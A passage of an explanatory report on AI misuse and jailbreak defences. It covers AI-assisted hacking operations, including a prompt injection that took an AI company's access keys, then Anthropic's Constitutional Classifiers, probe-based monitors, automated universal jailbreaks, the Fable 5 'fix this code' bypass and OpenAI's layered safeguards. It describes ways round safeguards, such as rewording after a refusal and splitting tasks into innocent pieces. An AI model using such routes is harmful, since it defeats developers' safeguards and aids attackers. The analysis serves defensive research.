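
### Human direction, automated execution

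State spies, criminals and lone activists have since adopted the espionage group's way of working, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The most difficult part of the preparation has become easier, because publicly available software now does much of what the espionage group had to build for itself.

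The amount of automation varied. Some users only asked Claude to help write malicious software. A Russian espionage group had it run commands inside victims' networks, while a person chose each target. In other operations, groups of agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. People generally still chose the victims, reviewed the results and turned them into money.

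More automation did not always mean more harm. Anthropic says a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases. Automation mainly made operations cheaper and faster, which makes more victims worth attacking. Anthropic selected these as notable cases, so they cannot show how common each approach is.

A Russian-speaking criminal group used prompt injection, the kind of attack that the competitions test, as one stage in a longer operation. The group planted instructions in a system that an AI company used for automated evaluations, and the system gave it the company's access keys for several AI services. The group used those keys to continue its attacks, then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. A prompt injection that works only occasionally can be enough for this purpose, because the attacker can try it on many companies and needs it to work only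 once on each.

Stolen keys also make attackers harder to trace, because the activity appears under the name of the customer whose keys were stolen. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against political parties, media and related organisations. The activist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14.

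## Classifiers around the model: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic stopped these hacking operations only after they had begun, by closing the accounts behind them. The company wants to block dangerous answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before the user can read them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system it built to do this, using separate classifiers around the model.

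The system mainly targets universal jailbreaks because a narrow jailbreak that yields one answer is of limited use to a novice. Making the kind of weapon the system guards against takes many steps, and a novice can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues also tried training the model itself on successful attacks, but in early experiments the training did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

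### From a written list to two classifiers

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For instance, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories keep the classifiers from treating all chemistry as dangerous.

Anthropic then turns the list into training data by using a language model without safety training to write requests in every category, along with answers to them. Programs produce more examples by translating these, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks. The researchers also add harmless material from contractors. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

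The researchers use this data to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after every token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Once the system has cut off an answer, a lower estimate later on can't bring it back. The training gradually takes this into account. At the start, the estimate at each token counts separately. By the end, the estimate that counts is the highest one so far:

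estimate after t tokens = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_t)

Here s is the score at a single token. One premature high score now makes the estimate too high for the rest of a harmless answer, so the classifier learns to raise its score only when it is confident.

An attacker has to get a request past the input classifier, a useful answer out of the model, and that answer past the output classifier. The visitor who got the theatre's password in a poem would still have to get the poem past the output classifier. This makes the attack multi-step, and a change that helps the attacker get past one layer can make another layer harder to get past.

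### Ten questions and no universal jailbreak

Anthropic tested a prototype through a two-month bounty programme. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three of them blocked by the classifiers. Participants had to find one method that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed. The top prize was $15,000, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

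The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is conservative. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort from usage logs and participants' reports, and their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

A grading program passed an answer if it earned at least half as many points as an unrestricted model's answers. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six even with all their reports combined.

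One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked, but an attacker would still have received the text.

In many of the best reports, participants exploited the grading, either by asking a milder question or by drawing out very long answers that scored points through length. The scores may therefore make the classifiers look weaker than they were. But half the detail was enough for full payment, so participants had little reason to push for more.

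The researchers later replayed a sample of the bounty prompts with different layers switched on. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it, so refusal training did very little against these attackers. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low probably because many attackers had altered the question so much that even an unrestricted model's answer didn't count as a success.

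Sharma and colleagues also tried to work out what partial success would be worth to someone attempting a long process. They assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's result. For a process of ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time would be

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Retries and partial answers would improve the attacker's chances, and the researchers present their model only as an illustration.

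The prototype was also far too strict for the public. It would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

### A version with fewer refusals

For the revised version, the researchers expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. They tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time on Claude without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. This was a static test, although it included kinds of attack that were not in the classifiers' training data.

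The revised classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about four extra refusals per thousand conversations. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that would be 19 extra refusals, too few to distinguish from chance. The paper calls the increase absolute, though some accounts give it as "0.38%", which could suggest a tiny relative change.

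The version with this low refusal rate covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improvements to the broader list from the bounty, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The classifiers also refused noticeably more often when people asked harmless questions about chemistry.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post, nobody cleared all eight in the first five days. Four entrants did so on the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's jailbreak was borderline universal, because it needed changes for some questions and, for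 the last one, parts of the answer. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic counted as participants only the 339 people who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats. In all, 13,960 people tried, spending more than 10,000 hours. Those who cleared every level made up 1.2% of the 339 participants and 0.03% of everyone who tried.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness those people found. But a real attacker would have had more than a week, and the most determined participants may have had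 less, because Anthropic announced the cash prizes only on the third day.

In May, Anthropic (2025) opened another bounty, by invitation only, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants tested updated classifiers, first on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then on the new Claude Opus 4.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The original output classifier checked only the answer, which can look harmless without the question. If a visitor asks the theatre's bot whether the password is a flower, the reply "Yes" looks harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which checks the request and then checks the answer together with the request.

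Attackers who disguise their requests also get worse answers from the model. In one test, Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science exam fell from 74% to 32% with one kind of disguise and 49% with another. This difference worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance even less.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, so that the exchange classifier ran only on suspicious exchanges. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it never refuses anything itself. OpenAI's monitors also work in two stages, though the first detects dangerous topics rather than jailbreaks.

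The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a model writes, it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

score at token t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, the paper estimates 377,000 operations per token for a probe and about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

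Training the probe is awkward because each example carries a single label for the whole exchange. Two conversations with the theatre's bot may open with the same chat about flowers, and only one may end with the password. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues first average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't set off an alarm. Then they weight the error at each position:

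weight at token t ∝ exp(average score at t)

The weight is close to zero where the probe detects no harm, so the probe isn't penalized for classifying the chat about flowers as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and therefore a heavy penalty.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agreed more often, so combining them helped less.

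Red-teamers attacked each version with eight forbidden questions. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets at least half the detail of an unrestricted model on more than five of them, and as universal if it does so on all eight:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Ordinary queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
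| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts this at about 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the newer paper's own measurements, the old design flagged 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate versions also flagged fewer queries than the final one.

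The evidence of greater robustness is thinner, because it rests on so few discoveries. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average. If discoveries were independent random events, the chance of finding none would then be

e^(−1.14) ≈ 32%

So red-teamers could quite easily have found no universal jailbreak in the final system even if it had been no stronger than the old one. They found only one high-risk vulnerability, which also suggests the final system was stronger, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time even if it wasn't. The questions and payments also changed partway through the series.

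### From people to programs

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, give a different reason not to rely on such tests. They accept that time-limited human red-teaming may be a good guide to how well a system resists attackers of low or medium skill, but argue that it could severely overestimate the system's security against more skilled attackers.

Participants in the bounty for the two-stage version found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Experts outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first fully automated universal attack on this kind of system.

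That attack took months of research and development, while Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist people with less skill and time. It also triggered many flags. The UK AI Security Institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and says the repeated flags would probably have gotten ordinary accounts banned. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries, as well as checking each exchange.

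A search like this would be easy to notice. If a system flags 0.05% of ordinary queries, a hundred of them will produce 0.05 flags on average, so fifty flags from one user in an afternoon would stand out. Chemists and biologists will have more false alarms than most users, so a sensible developer would investigate their accounts before closing them. If a search caused 10,000 flags and the developer closed each account after fifty, the attacker would need 200 accounts, and a monitor that compared queries across accounts might detect that they were all being used for the same task.

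Monitoring of this kind works best while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. A finished universal jailbreak may trigger few flags, and the person using it may not be the person who found it. The developer would then need to discover the jailbreak some other way and block it quickly. Sharma and colleagues had already called for both monitoring and rapid response in their 2025 paper.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that refusals look the same and take the same time whichever layer caused them, so that an attacker can't work on the layers one by one. They also recommend that developers keep their classifiers, and any closely related models, out of public reach, and train the classifiers on private data so that they differ from the models an attacker can practise on.

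### Measuring security in hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long it takes to break a system, because a success rate is not very useful when experts can always succeed eventually. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological weapons, the Institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. For the later one, they needed more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and had to develop a new attack. The Institute had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

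The improvement varied by type of request and by model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's tests, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between half an hour and five hours. Open-weight models remained easy to jailbreak, since anyone who runs one can leave out the classifiers.

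Davies attributes the increase from ten minutes to seven hours more to companies' investment in classifiers and training than to smarter models. In Gray Swan's 2025 agent competition, more capable models were barely safer. The Institute found that scores on a science exam accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), though the attacks in that competition did not test biology safeguards.

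Davies calls the time taken a "pretty rough metric". It depends on one team's skill and luck, and on what the team learned from breaking earlier systems. Better tools could shorten the time without any change in the safeguards. Seven expert hours are also not comparable with the 3,700 hours of the public challenge, which are the combined total for hundreds of people, most of whom failed. Automation makes the measure even harder to interpret, because a program may take months to develop and then run with hardly any human work.

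The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for malicious hacking requests. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, adds prices to the July 2026 tests by Timm and colleagues. It estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with the group's automated toolkit. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, which is a lower bar than Anthropic's. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which have classifiers or monitors around the model, both resisted the toolkit, and the group estimates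 that a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000. These prices assume an attacker who puts in little effort. On some models, an expert who learned from the early results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

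## Claude Fable 5: a narrow jailbreak and a government order

Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that resisted FAR.AI's toolkit in July 2026, had only just become available again. Anthropic had released it on 9 June and withdrawn it three days later because of a US government order. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round the model's safeguards by asking it to repair faulty code. Anthropic considered this a minor finding, while the government treated it as a threat to national security.

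### One model in two versions

Anthropic released the same model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organisations that defend important software, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers. When the classifiers detect a risky request about hacking or biology, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model like this.

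Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an idea of what the classifiers block. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 9%. In a test on part of the Chrome browser, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model may have done some of the work by then.

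### What testers found

According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Fable 5 went through 1,000 hours of testing without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. The system card also gives 1,000 hours for a public contest run with Gray Swan, but the participants attacked a stand-in, Opus 4.8 with nearly the same classifiers. In about 100,000 attempts to get it to complete whole hacking tasks, they found two narrow jailbreaks, both for simpler tasks, and no universal one.

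A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and none succeeded, but this adds very little evidence that the model is robust. At the public contest's rate of one success in 50,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 successes on average. Real attackers could also connect a program to the model or go back a step after being blocked, which participants could not do.

Anthropic's own automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without refusing, could spend up to 400 turns on a task and split it into pieces. It completed 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards, and 5% against Fable 5.

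The UK AI Security Institute got further, and within a few hours its experts had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get an agent to take several harmful steps in a row, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task before the launch. The Institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

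Outside testing after the launch also found gaps. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Static disguises almost always failed, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026), from a company with its own scanning tool, counts 130 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the suspension cut testing short.

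### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the launch, the jailbreaker Pliny announced having "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes an attack that used several agents, and screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, a post on his security blog, that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

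Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, but the separate classifiers still worked.

The two sides disagreed partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic counted only attacks that got past the classifiers and gave real help with something dangerous, which is narrower than the usual meaning. The handover to Opus 4.8 adds to the confusion, since a screenshot of a conversation with Fable 5 may show Opus's answer. In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal technique but did not publish it, so outsiders could not test it.

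### The order of 12 June

The government acted on a different report. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had been testing Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the findings on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials.

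Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. and was given 90 minutes to take both versions down, with no details of the threat.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order's legal basis was very shaky because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

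Most of the government's account comes from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's hacking abilities. He found it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could call that anything but serious (New Kerala, 2026). An official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as comparable threats because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

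The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The National Security Agency had reportedly wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon in a separate dispute, but Sacks said this had nothing to do with the order.

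### What the Amazon researchers did

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially "asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any software flaws". The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she says Anthropic is not paying her.

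In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

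A person found this jailbreak by reading one refusal and changing the wording, a simpler search than much of what people did to ChatGPT in 2022. The result could still be useful to an attacker. Kahn (2026) explains in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so someone with bad intentions could use the repairs to locate the flaws.

Anthropic then gave the same code problems to weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company's statement of 12 June had not mentioned Fable 5's exploit code.

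About a hundred security professionals signed an open letter that opposed the order and said other models could do this work. Their general point is somewhat credible because they use such models in their jobs. But Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so the letter does not independently confirm Anthropic's test.

The test supports Anthropic's claim that the researchers had obtained nothing new, but it doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done with harder code. If the same request had made it find flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find, an attacker would have gained a great deal. Anthropic reported no test of this. The company was judging the jailbreak by what the researchers had got out of the model, while Sacks was judging it by what the model could do without its safeguards.

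Anthropic had encouraged people to share Sacks's view. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes the irony that, after months of warning about the hacking abilities of Mythos-class models, the company had to argue that models already on sale could do similar things.

### The return and its cost

On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the reported technique, and it says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which the government had found inadequate in June, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

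The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many. In June, Moussouris wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been right about the effect on defenders, but wrong that the technique could not be blocked. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that defenders now get a weaker model for everyday work while attackers can use foreign and open-weight models.

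Anthropic can loosen a classifier that proves too strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that made the biology classifier flag far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

### Why the line is hard to draw

Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software, and for much of that work they would send a model the same request. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published the four groups into which its classifiers are supposed to sort requests about cybersecurity:

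| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
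| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already known flaws | Allow, though mistakes will happen |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking in the third group a safety margin. The margin also catches some benign requests, and the company made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If a jailbreak gets only into this margin, Anthropic thinks the content it unlocks is probably harmless, and it puts the Amazon technique in this category.

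Suppose the theatre's web designer gives Fable 5 the code for the booking page and asks it to fix any mistakes. The model finds and corrects a flaw that lets anyone read another customer's booking by changing a number in the page's address. A thief with a copy of the code could send the same message, and the classifier couldn't tell from the request whether it came from the designer or the thief. The thief could then get the same answer and use the flaw before the theatre installed the repair.

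The groups also depend on facts that may not be available when the request arrives. Finding a flaw is low-risk if other models could find it and high-risk otherwise, but nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, so the classifier has to guess from the code and the conversation.

The exploit demonstration in the Amazon report is hard to place in Anthropic's scheme. Anthropic puts exploit writing in the high-risk group and says it blocks automatic exploit generation, yet it described the report as involving only routine defensive work. Both can be true if the code only checked whether a repair worked, since such a check may have to attempt the attack. Going by the published list, though, the demonstration looks like something the classifiers should have caught.

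### Rating a jailbreak

Security professionals have a standard scale for rating software flaws, but in June there was none for jailbreaks, so there was no agreed point at which a government should step in. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 for informative findings to CJS-4 for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A finding's level depends on its total score for four criteria, which can be applied to the Amazon report as follows.

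**Capability gain** is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have. A score of zero ends the assessment with a rating of CJS-0. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique scores zero, because weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration.

**Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the jailbreak works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero. Amazon's technique worked on several flaws, and people can ask a model to fix any program, so it should score above zero. But the researchers only got help with finding flaws and, in one case, showing how to exploit one, not with stealing data or spreading through a network.

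**Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. The request took no skill and worked after one refusal, which suggests a high score, though the manual steps that followed would lower it.

**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. The technique would now receive the top score because the press has described it in detail. Even before that, a programmer could have found it by accident.

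The June technique therefore looks fairly serious on some criteria but gets the lowest rating because of the first, capability gain. An assessor who thought it would also work on harder code could give it a point or more for capability gain, and the other scores would then count. Anthropic's scale also lets assessors raise a rating when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability and has no quick fix. Moussouris's argument that no one can remove the ability to repair code could support a higher rating, though she meant it as a reason to leave the model alone.

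Ratings can also change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have rated highly if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would also get a lower rating whenever a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though the world may be no safer.

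Anthropic proposed the scale after the dispute, and the scale's decisive criterion matches the argument the company had made in June. That is a reason for others to check the scores. The criterion is still sensible, because someone who can get the same help from an unrestricted model has little reason to jailbreak Fable 5.

### Whether the attack worked

The Amazon researchers' attack worked in the sense that it got the model to do something it had just refused to do. A criminal trying to break into a company would need much more. The model would have to find a flaw the company had not fixed, write a reliable exploit and then move through the network. Splitting the job into innocent-looking tasks, as the espionage group did in 2025, might help, but Anthropic trained these classifiers mainly on long agent tasks to counter that tactic.

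Judged by how much it would help a criminal, the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak was more worrying than Amazon's. It worked for exploiting flaws as well as finding them, and it sometimes kept working while an agent took several harmful steps. It would score lower on discoverability, because experts had to develop it and did not publish the method. Anthropic described the Institute's results in the system card on 9 June, three days before the government ordered the restrictions in response to a jailbreak that asked the model to fix code.

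## GPT-5.6: automated search and outside experts against one layered system

Eight days after Claude Fable 5 returned, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new family of three models. The most capable is called Sol. OpenAI treats all three as highly capable at hacking and biology, and protects them with several layers of safeguards. Automated programs and outside experts both searched this system for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's programs used a very large amount of computing power, and the best attack they found stopped working after OpenAI made fixes. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

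### The layers a request has to pass

If someone asks Sol to break into the theatre's booking system and copy the customer list, the model itself should refuse, because OpenAI trained it to turn down such requests. In tests of this layer alone, Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. It responded safely to 94.3% of the most dangerous biology requests, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, but it wrongly refused only about 1% of harmless biology questions, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5.

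If a user gets past the model's refusal, activation classifiers may still stop the answer. Like the probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers, they read the model's internal activations as it writes. If the activations suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue. Only Sol and the mid-range model, Terra, have this layer, which OpenAI uses for higher-risk cases.

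A topic classifier also scans every conversation for content related to the two risk areas, without judging whether the content is harmful. Anything it flags goes to a reasoning monitor, a language model that identifies which category of threat, if any, an answer belongs to and blocks dangerous answers. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the classifier and monitor together caught 94.8% of the biology cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, which is a good reason to have other layers.

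Account enforcement covers what a user does over time. An account that crosses a risk threshold, for instance by repeatedly trying to chain exploits, may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can block more of the account's requests, cut off its access to the riskiest abilities, or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest. OpenAI admits that enforcement is imprecise and may affect people doing useful defensive work.

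Trusted access loosens the other layers for verified people and organisations with legitimate work in security or biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol completed 5% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under normal access and 90% under one of the trusted-access programmes. An attacker who took over a trusted account would need no jailbreak for much of this work. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on extra account security, and it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests.

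OpenAI says Sol's safeguards together block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models, and accepts that they will also hinder harmless users. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, those users can retry a request on a less capable model.

### A search lasting 700,000 GPU-hours

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks took more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. The programs used several techniques, including optimisation and reinforcement learning, so they belong broadly to the same families as GCG and its successors.

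OpenAI tested the resulting attacks on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks for agents. An attack succeeded only if the model solved the task, which could take hundreds of tool calls, and no safeguard stopped it. This is more demanding than the test in many jailbreak studies, where a judge decides whether a reply looks harmful. An attack can pass that test while leaving the model too confused to finish a real task.

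The best universal jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0%, so the safeguards stopped about seven-eighths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and reran the same attack, which this time solved none of the tasks. The retest was static, because OpenAI had studied that attack and changed the system to stop it. The result therefore doesn't show how the system would handle a modified or new attack. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

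### Experts who could see the safeguards

Four private red-teaming organisations also looked for universal jailbreaks, starting on 3 June and using both manual and automated attacks. OpenAI let them read the reasoning monitor's chain of thought (the text it generates before blocking or allowing an answer) and see the classifiers' verdicts immediately. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

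The UK AI Security Institute had the same information, plus the exact wording of the policies that the monitor enforces. It reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, OpenAI improved the system, and the Institute attacked again. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity. Some worked throughout long agent tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. The Institute often developed them within hours, and they did not appear to weaken the model on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the Institute reported, but the Institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

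These results are better evidence about the system's security than the 0%, because each round tested a repaired system against attacks that OpenAI had not yet seen. But they don't show how long a criminal would need to find a jailbreak. The Institute could read why the monitor had objected to an attempt. A criminal with an ordinary account would see little more than a block, and so would learn less from each attempt and probably need many more of them. The failures would also count against the account.

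The results also can't show whether people or programs are better at finding jailbreaks, because OpenAI does not say how much of the Institute's work was manual. The Institute builds automated attacks too, including the one that beat Anthropic's classifiers in February.

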